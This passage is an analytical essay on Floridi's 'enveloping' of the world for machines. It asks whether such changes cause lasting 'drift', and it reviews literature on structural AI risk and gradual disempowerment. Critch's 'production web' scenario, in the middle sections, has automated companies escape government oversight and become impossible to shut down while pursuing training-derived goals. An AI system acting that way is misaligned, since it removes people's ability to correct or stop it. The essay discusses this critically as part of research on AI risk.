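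A change in how people see the world can lead to a change in the world itself, and the reverse can also happen. A forester who thinks only of timber is more likely to plant in rows, and a child who has known only planted rows may grow up believing that all woods look like that. The distinction is still useful because the remedies differ. A lecture might change the forester's outlook, but changing the wood would require replanting it.

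Floridi expresses the contrast in terms of Kant's distinction between the world as it appears to us and the world as it is in itself. On this view, we can't know the world in itself, but we act on it directly. When he eats an apple, Floridi says, he eats the apple itself, not an appearance of it. He concludes that people are redesigning a world whose ultimate nature they may never know.

That seems consistent with what he told Searle, since a cook can change an egg without knowing any chemistry. But if people can envelop a world without knowing its ultimate nature, enveloping can't depend on the world being made of information, and the theory of enveloping needs no view about that nature.

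It is harder to say when this began. Floridi admits that any starting point may be arbitrary, and wonders whether the wheel or writing should count, but he places the turning point at the change from analogue to digital technology, which he dates roughly to Turing. Lanzieri draws on the French philosopher Henri Bergson, who regarded making tools as part of the evolution of life, to argue that re-ontologising has in a sense always been under way. The history of streets and square rooms supports this, though digital technology has made enveloping faster and extended it to new places.

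### Which claims need the infosphere?

The idea of the infosphere adds nothing to an explanation of a single change to a building. When a Japanese landlord connects a lift to a cleaning robot's software, we can already explain what changed, who paid for it and how a technician could remove it. The same is true when a website's owner adds an interface for AI agents.

The idea of the infosphere becomes useful when changes made by different people start to affect one another. Floridi, as Lanzieri explains, distinguishes three kinds of technology. The first kind stands between a person and a tree, as an axe does, and the second stands between a person and another technology, as a screwdriver does with a screw. In the third kind, technologies interact with each other and people stay outside the process, as when a phone connects itself to a Wi-Fi network. With this third kind, the infosphere begins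 to emerge as an environment, because a change to one system can alter what another does without anyone arranging it.

People can connect changes too, often without realising it. Suppose a retired man without a smartphone has an appointment at a clinic in the landlord's building. The landlord has replaced the entrance buzzer with a lock that opens to a code on a visitor's phone, which seemed acceptable because the clinic's receptionist could let in anyone who knocked. A year later the clinic replaced the receptionist with a check-in screen, which seemed acceptable because patients could already get into the building. Meanwhile the bus company took down the paper timetable at the stop outside, since nearly all its passengers use an app. Someone who assessed any one of these changes when it was made might reasonably have approved it, but the man faces all three on the same morning and can't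 get into the building.

Thinking of the infosphere as one environment, like the biosphere, draws attention to this combined effect. Draining one field may do little harm to a region's birds, but a naturalist who studies only one field at a time won't notice when the last wet field is gone.

Grunwald's test still applies. A plainer phrase such as "the digital environment" would cover the lock and the screen, but not the paper timetable. In Floridi's narrow sense, removing a printed notice changes the infosphere just as much as launching an app does. This is an advantage of the word, because people who rely on paper, counters and receptionists are often the ones who lose out when machines take over.

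The broad sense adds nothing to this example, since the man would be locked out whatever reality is made of. The narrow sense has a drawback, because nobody owns the infosphere or is responsible for it, whereas the landlord, the clinic and the bus company each made a decision and could reverse it. Someone who wants to help the man should use the narrow sense to find out how the changes combine, and then ask the landlord to put back the buzzer.

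## What the cases share, and whether they amount to drift

In the invented example, three decisions that each seemed reasonable kept a man out of a clinic. The seven cases in the earlier sections are real, and the four questions from the opening section make them easier to compare. Roads have two rows in the table because the streets of the 1920s and today's robotaxis differ so much.

| Case | What people changed for the machine | Gains and losses | Who decided and who paid | Can people undo it? |
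|---|---|---|---|---|
| Games and laundry | Proofs written as code and chores recorded for training, but not the home | New proofs and folded clothes; some loss of privacy for the people recorded | AI companies and mathematicians | Yes, since the home stayed as it was |
| Streets for cars, 1920s | Who had a right to the roadway, then the roadway itself | Speed for motorists; less space for children and walkers | Cities decided, pressed by motor clubs; walkers bore much of the cost | The laws quickly, the suburbs hardly at all |
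| Streets for robotaxis | Stored maps and remote staff | Fewer injuries; blocked streets in a power cut | Waymo, with permission from the authorities | Yes, by withdrawing the cars |
| Workplaces | Closed floors and moving shelves at Amazon; lift standards and plans for packed meals in Japan | Quicker deliveries and fewer severe injuries at Amazon, but more strains | Companies; workers had little say | Managers can, workers can't |
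| Websites | Labels, guide files and separate interfaces for AI agents | Cheaper, quicker tasks; no measured loss for human visitors | Site owners and website builders | Yes, by deleting the addition |
| Danish laws | Registered facts in place of an official's judgement | Fast, predictable decisions; a worse result for some unusual cases | Parliament, with ministries and developers settling the details | Yes, by passing another law |
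| Reports and job applications | Choice of words, and how people describe themselves | Perhaps a better score; readers learn less | Companies and applicants, who often guess | Yes, but anyone who stops alone may lose out |
| Danish Business Authority | Limits on what its models receive and may do | Errors are easier to catch; the models adapt more slowly | The authority and its staff | Yes, and staff can switch a model off |

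Drift is a lasting loss that some people bear, without having chosen it, to accommodate a machine. The streets of the 1920s come closest to it, though the machine there was a car with a human driver.

Two other cases fit in part. Danish debtors lost the chance to explain their finances before the state deducted money from them. Parliament voted for this, but a change can be legitimate without being chosen by the people it burdens. At Amazon, pickers had little say in their targets, and strains were more common at robotic sites. But severe injuries were less common there, and managers could lower the targets immediately without rearranging the warehouse.

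On present evidence, the remaining cases are not drift. Nobody has shown that pages got worse for people because of AI agents, or that an applicant lost a job by posing as more analytical. We can learn more from how the cases differ than from counting them, because they are illustrations of enveloping, not a random sample that could show how common drift is.

### Why some changes did more harm than others

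The cases differ most clearly in whether people added something for the machine or replaced something that other people were using. A robotaxi's map doesn't change the street, and an airline's interface for agents doesn't change its web pages. But the same wording of a law has to serve both the computer and the official, and people and machines have to share a street's limited width. Harm is more likely where people and machines need the same thing and can't each have their own.

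It also matters whether the people who decide on a change bear its drawbacks. A household that buys a dishwasher puts up with the noise itself. The motor clubs didn't have to find children somewhere else to play, and a manager who raises a picking target doesn't get the sore shoulders. People who don't bear the drawbacks can make a bad trade without intending to or even noticing.

Whether a change is reversible depends on who wants to reverse it, so we should ask whether the people it leaves worse off can undo it. Amazon could slow its stations in an afternoon, but a picker can't. A job applicant can stop exaggerating at any time, but might not get the job as a result.

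### How one change could lead to the next

For drift to be a general tendency, and not just an occasional accident, one adaptation would have to encourage another. The most plausible mechanism has four steps:

1. Somebody adapts an environment, which makes machines cheaper to use there.
2. More people use machines, so further adaptation is worth more.
3. The version made for people loses customers, and its owner spends less on it.
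4. The remaining customers have to learn to use the machine version or get someone, or something, to use it for them.

There is good evidence that adaptation makes machines cheaper to use. In the experiment with four online shops, interfaces made for machines cut the average cost of a task by about half or more. The evidence is weaker that machine use then leads to further adaptation, since site owners published llms.txt files that hardly any machine read. None of the studies in the earlier sections measured whether the version made for people lost customers or was maintained less as a result.

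Hiring may come closest to a complete loop. *Gradual Disempowerment Monthly Roundup*, a collection of warning signs about AI's effects on society, quotes an article in *The Atlantic* on the job market. Applicants who can't get an interview send more applications and use ChatGPT to write them. Employers are flooded with similar applications and filter them with software, so fewer applicants ever reach a person. The evidence is anecdotal, but both sides are acting sensibly and making things worse for each other.

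An invented example shows how the last two steps could work. A staffed counter costs a company 30 a year, and each of its 100 customers brings in 1. At first all of them use the counter, so it earns 70 more than it costs. The company then introduces an app, and 20 customers switch to it each year. After three years, the counter has 40 customers and still earns 10 more than it costs. After four years, it has 20 customers and loses 10, so the company closes it.

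Suppose that 12 of those 20 can use the app but prefer the counter, and the other 8 can't use the app. When the counter closes, the 12 switch to the app and the 8 go without the service. The company closes the counter once it has fewer than 30 customers, whether or not they can use the app, so a counter with 29 customers would close even if all 29 relied on it.

A company that calculated more carefully would close the counter sooner. Customers who move to the app keep paying, so the company loses only those who leave. If 8 people can't use the app and everyone else would put up with it, the company gains by closing the counter as soon as the app is ready, because it saves 30 and loses 8. It would hesitate only if a rival still had a counter and could take its other customers too.

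The counter may also be worth more than it earns. If each of the 8 would pay up to 5 a year for it, closing it saves 30 but takes away something worth 40 to them. The company could keep it open by charging them 4 each, but people who can't use an app would pay four times as much as everybody else. Or all 100 customers could share the cost at only 0.30 each, but a competitor without a counter could charge less.

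### Why reopening is harder than staying open

Suppose the company later wants to reopen its counter. Finding premises, buying equipment and training staff would cost 60. To recover that within three years, the company needs an extra 20 a year, so the counter must now attract 50 customers instead of 30. This means 40 customers would have been enough to keep the counter open but are too few to justify reopening it. Customers are also harder to attract by then, because most have got used to the app.

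Social scientists call this kind of persistence lock-in. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, explains that it often comes more from money already spent, settled routines and the need to do what everyone else does than from one technology being better. Railway track width is an example. Britain settled a dispute over it with an Act of Parliament in 1846, and in the United States the Union's victory in the Civil War helped one width replace more than twenty others. A choice like this is very hard to reverse, but it doesn't obviously leave passengers worse off, so lock-in on its own is not drift.

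Skills can be lost as well as premises. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) describes a simulation of 100 people who each decide, in every round, whether to do a task themselves or delegate it to an AI. Doing the task builds skill, and delegating lets it decay. How much people delegate also depends on how far their skill falls short of the AI's and how much their neighbours delegate. In some rounds the AI is unavailable, and everyone has to do the task themselves.

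In the simulation, skill runs from 0 to 1, and the amount a person gains from practice is proportional to

(skill + a small constant) × (1 − skill).

If the constant is, say, 0.01, someone with a skill of 0.5 gains 0.255 units in the time someone with a skill of 0.02 gains 0.029. A person who has forgotten nearly everything relearns almost nine times more slowly than one who is half-trained. This follows from the formula the researchers chose, and a real clerk with a good teacher might do better.

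*Competitive and Complementary Tools* (2026) goes further, with a model in which a person who has a powerful tool but is unsure what to aim for may reach a result fastest by letting the tool set the direction. To take that role back, the person would have to learn the tool's whole model of goals and methods, which is too large to be worth learning. This might describe an executive who has left a company's strategy to an AI for years. It describes a closed counter less well, because the company can reopen it by hiring a clerk, who doesn't need to learn how the app's software works.

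### Harm without misuse or malfunction

Nobody in the example of the counter is malicious, and the app works as intended. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, argue that people who study AI risk tend to overlook harms of this kind. Most discussions, they write, divide the risks into misuse, where someone uses AI unethically, and accidents, where a system behaves in ways nobody intended. Both categories focus on the last step before the harm. They add a structural perspective, which considers how a technology changes the situations in which people make decisions.

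Zwetsloot and Dafoe's main illustration of structural risk is the European railways before the First World War. On one account, interlocking timetables forced governments to decide quickly whether to mobilise, and to mobilise fully or not at all, which helped to turn a crisis into a large war. Historians still debate how much the railways mattered, but the example shows how a technology that works as designed can do harm by narrowing people's choices. Zwetsloot and Dafoe also compare structural risk to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what triggered the slide.

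Zwetsloot and Dafoe suggest asking whether the risk would stay much the same if one person behaved differently. A kinder manager might keep the counter open for a year or two, but would still face competitors with lower costs. A rule that every company must keep a counter would remove that pressure, because none of them could then gain by closing one. This is why Zwetsloot and Dafoe recommend shared norms and institutions for structural problems.

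What looks like an accident can also have structural causes. Zwetsloot and Dafoe report that the Uber car that killed Elaine Herzberg in 2018 detected her early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off. They feared that an overly sensitive brake would make the car look bad compared with its competitors, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing the programme.

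Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, explains why such a process may continue no matter who takes part. He compares it to a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one friend wanders off, the rest keep going and that friend catches up, and it hardly matters who walks in front. It may be easier to persuade the whole group to go elsewhere than to keep one friend away from the restaurant alone.

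Critch then imagines a "production web". Companies buy software that does most of a manager's job, and those that don't buy it fall behind. The automated companies increasingly trade with each other. Banks run by people are too slow for them, so the companies switch to digital currencies, and governments can no longer follow what they are doing. Goods are cheap and plentiful, which makes it hard to prove harm in court. By the time people realise that the companies are not working for humanity's long-term good, the factories are too well defended, and too closely tied to basic needs, to shut down. Production finally uses up things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland and drinking water.

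In other versions of the story, engineers lose their jobs before managers do, or the banks automate and keep up. These versions end the same way because competition rewards whoever produces faster. Critch therefore recommends reducing competitive pressure as well as making each AI system behave well. He adds that some self-sustaining processes are good, such as competition to find better ways of regulating AI.

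The story shows how a disaster could happen without a villain, but not that such a disaster is likely. The companies presumably still have shareholders who need food and water, so it is not clear why software that did what its owners wanted would use up their drinking water. Critch answers that nobody really knows the software's goals, which came from training it to be productive. So the story does depend partly on faulty machines, even if no single fault causes the disaster.

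### Gradual disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit and colleagues extended this kind of argument from companies to society as a whole, arguing that people could permanently lose influence over the economy, culture and government without any AI seizing power. People now have some influence over these systems because they take part in them as workers, artists, voters and officials. If AI did these jobs better and more cheaply, the systems would depend less on people, which would weaken the incentive to serve them. Losses in one area would make losses in the others more likely, for example when companies that employ few people use their profits to influence politicians.

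Kulveit and colleagues think making each AI system do what its designers intend would not be enough to prevent this. In *Position*, the version of their paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, they write that "no one has a concrete plausible plan for stopping gradual human disempowerment".

The argument resembles the case of the counter on the scale of a society, since a company keeps its counter only while it needs the customers who use it. But neither Zwetsloot and Dafoe nor Critch mention enveloping, and it plays no part in Kulveit and colleagues' argument. Floridi keeps enveloping well apart from stories about machines taking over. The connection is an inference from similar mechanisms, and the weaknesses of one theory don't necessarily apply to the others.

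There is some historical evidence that institutions serve people partly because they need those people. *Tearing at the Seams?* (von Knebel, 2026) reviews research on why ruling groups gave other people the vote. European countries passed most of their universal suffrage laws around the time of major wars, when governments needed large armies and higher taxes. Industrial employers also came to need educated workers, which gave those workers more bargaining power. Automation could weaken both reasons for extending the vote. However, the review focuses on reforms that rulers began or helped along. It omits revolutions and largely omits other influences, such as a country's earlier experience of political pluralism. It therefore supports the idea that needing people was one cause of democracy, but we can't infer that democracy would end if that need disappeared.

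*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance*, an essay from March 2026, describes how this might happen inside a government. It argues that institutions come to treat human judgement as an expensive bottleneck and delegate more decisions to AI. Officials lose the ability to make these decisions themselves, and then the ability to challenge them. People keep their votes, but the votes have little effect. The Danish debtors illustrate only the beginning of this sequence. Hearing each of them would have been slow, but they can still complain, and parliament can still change the law.

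Some recent evidence also supports the economic part of the argument. Scheid (2026) reports in *Labor share of economic growth hits new low* that American workers are receiving their smallest share of corporate growth in decades, and that AI could shrink it further. But the share can fall for many reasons, and workers with a smaller share of the economy may still have plenty of political influence.

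### Critics, and a test on real conversations

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an online critique, accepts that wages may disappear but denies that people would lose control of the economy. It points out that people would still own the companies and machines, so the income would go to them, and governments could tax AI systems' earnings. People would also remain the main buyers of films, news and music, even if AI made all of it. On this view, the likely danger is that a small group of owners and officials ends up with most of the power. For everybody to lose power, including presidents and the heads of AI companies, the AI would probably have to be misaligned, meaning that it pursued aims its developers or users didn't want.

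Two further points in the critique are that it might be a serious mistake *not* to hand decisions to AI that is well aligned and more competent than people, and that a gradual problem gives people time to understand it and respond, with AI to help them. Both points are reasonable, but the second assumes that people can still respond once they understand the problem. If reopening is harder than staying open, some of that time is less useful than it seems.

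*The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, a discussion on LessWrong, includes a reply by one of the original argument's authors to a similar criticism. The author argued that even if everyone had a perfectly loyal AI representative, the representatives might fail to solve problems that require cooperation. For example, two neighbouring states in an arms race might each send a brilliant AI diplomat. The diplomats might find a settlement, or they might invent new kinds of threats and commitments that make one harder to reach. The author was not certain, and said that the disagreement depends on whether cooperation gets easier or harder as everyone gets smarter together.

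Jedlička objects that these scenarios include only feedback that makes things worse. Societies also notice what is happening, argue about it and resist. Textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and Hollywood writers have gone on strike for limits on AI. Countries also differ in their laws and welfare systems, so Jedlička expects them to take different paths rather than slide towards the same result.

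This is a good objection to any claim that drift is inevitable, but a weaker reason to expect that people will win. Jedlička acknowledges that the direct effects of the machine-breaking were mostly short-lived, and Cincinnati's voters rejected the speed limiter that would have made cars adapt to walkers. People also resist more readily when a large group loses something visible, such as its jobs, than when a few people in each town lose a counter.

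The largest recent test concerns individuals, not society. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated, privacy-preserving method to analyse 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude. They looked for conversations that could lead users to form false beliefs, hand over moral judgements, or act against their own values. In one pattern, users had Claude write their romantic messages word for word and apparently sent them. Severe cases were rare. The most common severe type, a risk of distorted beliefs about reality, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand.

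In a separate set of user-rated conversations, moderate or severe cases appeared to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues don't know why, though a change in who submits ratings could explain it. Users also gave these cases a thumbs-up more often than average. This matters for drift because it suggests that people may not object at the time to a change that weakens their control.

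Sharma and colleagues make clear that the study doesn't test whether society is losing control of its institutions, but they suggest a possible connection that researchers have not yet tested. Before people have to compete with AI working alone, they will probably compete with people who use it. If those people express their own values less faithfully but work faster, and so win business, more of the economy and culture could come to reflect values that nobody fully holds.

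Testing the larger claim would require a clear definition. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that no formal framework yet defines gradual disempowerment, even for military systems alone. Researchers would also need to tell when AI adds to people's abilities and when it displaces their influence. Sharma and colleagues point out that someone who has satellite navigation but can no longer navigate by the stars has lost a skill without becoming less able to act on their own values.

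### Reasons to doubt a general drift

Capable machines need less adaptation of their surroundings, as Sunday's laundry robot and agents that use ordinary web pages show. When people and machines use the same version of a space or web page, its owner has two reasons to maintain it, so adaptation doesn't lead to neglect.

Better AI could also make the version for people cheaper to keep. Suppose a talking assistant could do the clerk's job for 5 a year instead of 30. The counter would then need only 5 customers to cover its cost, so the 8 who can't use the app would be enough to keep it open, provided the assistant could serve them. People who value the counter as a chance to talk to another person would still lose that chance, but the reason for closing the counter, that it cost so much more than the app, would no longer apply.

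However, a capable agent also makes it easier for customers to delegate their dealings with a company, and if most do, people will stop using the counter sooner. Which effect is stronger probably depends on whether companies use AI to improve service for people who find apps difficult, or only for customers who are already easy to serve.

Many adaptations for machines also help people, as wider doorways and clearer desktop programs do. This doesn't happen automatically, but a designer who considers both can usually get more from the same money.

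Buyers can protect a service when there are enough of them. Households that want a robot for the home they already have will not buy one that requires round walls, and robot makers have responded. This protection disappears when the people who object are few, poor, or, like warehouse pickers, not the customers.

Voters can protect smaller groups if others sympathise with them. American cities have repealed jaywalking laws, and Denmark's principles for digital-ready legislation require an alternative for people who can't communicate digitally. Disability law offers stronger protection, because the duty to provide access applies even when few customers need it. In the United States, for example, businesses open to the public generally have to make reasonable changes for disabled customers. That might keep the counter open for someone who can't use an app because of a disability, but perhaps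 not for someone who doesn't own a phone.

Together, these reasons make a general drift unlikely, but some cases are still at risk. The risk is greatest where people and machines must share one space or one rule, where the people who lose out are few and had no part in the decision, and where the old arrangement would be expensive to rebuild. Danish benefit rules and busy streets have more of these features than web pages or living rooms do.

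### From inconvenience to catastrophe

A closed counter is a serious problem for someone who depends on it, but it is very far from humanity losing control of its future. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines permanent disempowerment as losing meaningful influence over civilisation's direction and permanently lacking any realistic way to restore it. It adds that dependence on AI doesn't necessarily lead to this. A city's residents, for example, can depend completely on its electricity supply and still vote out the people who run it badly.

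To get from local drift to catastrophe, several more things would have to happen:

1. The losses would have to spread from a minority to most people, and from conveniences to essentials such as income, food and medical care.
2. People would have to lose their means of putting things right, including votes, property, strikes and courts.
3. They would have to have no realistic way of getting those means back.
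4. For people to die in large numbers, the systems would also have to withhold or use up what they need to live.

None of the seven cases gets past the beginning of this list. After the San Francisco power cut, Waymo suspended its own service, and officials told the company what they expected of it next time. Amazon's workers complained to senators, who investigated. The results may have been disappointing, but the people involved still had ways to object.

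*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a more direct route, in which widespread use of AI takes away people's jobs and leaves them unable to afford basic needs. Even here, losing a wage leads to hunger only if a government fails to provide for people in some other way. Preventing such a disaster would therefore depend mostly on how society introduces AI and shares what it produces.

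None of this requires enveloping. Enveloping could help machines replace people sooner, because a fairly simple machine can do the work in a warehouse or market arranged to suit it. But a machine capable enough to take over most human jobs would probably need few changes to its surroundings. The generality objection therefore weakens the case for drift through enveloping and may strengthen the case for gradual disempowerment. If machines can use the world as it is, human labour may become unnecessary even if stairs and web pages stay as they are.
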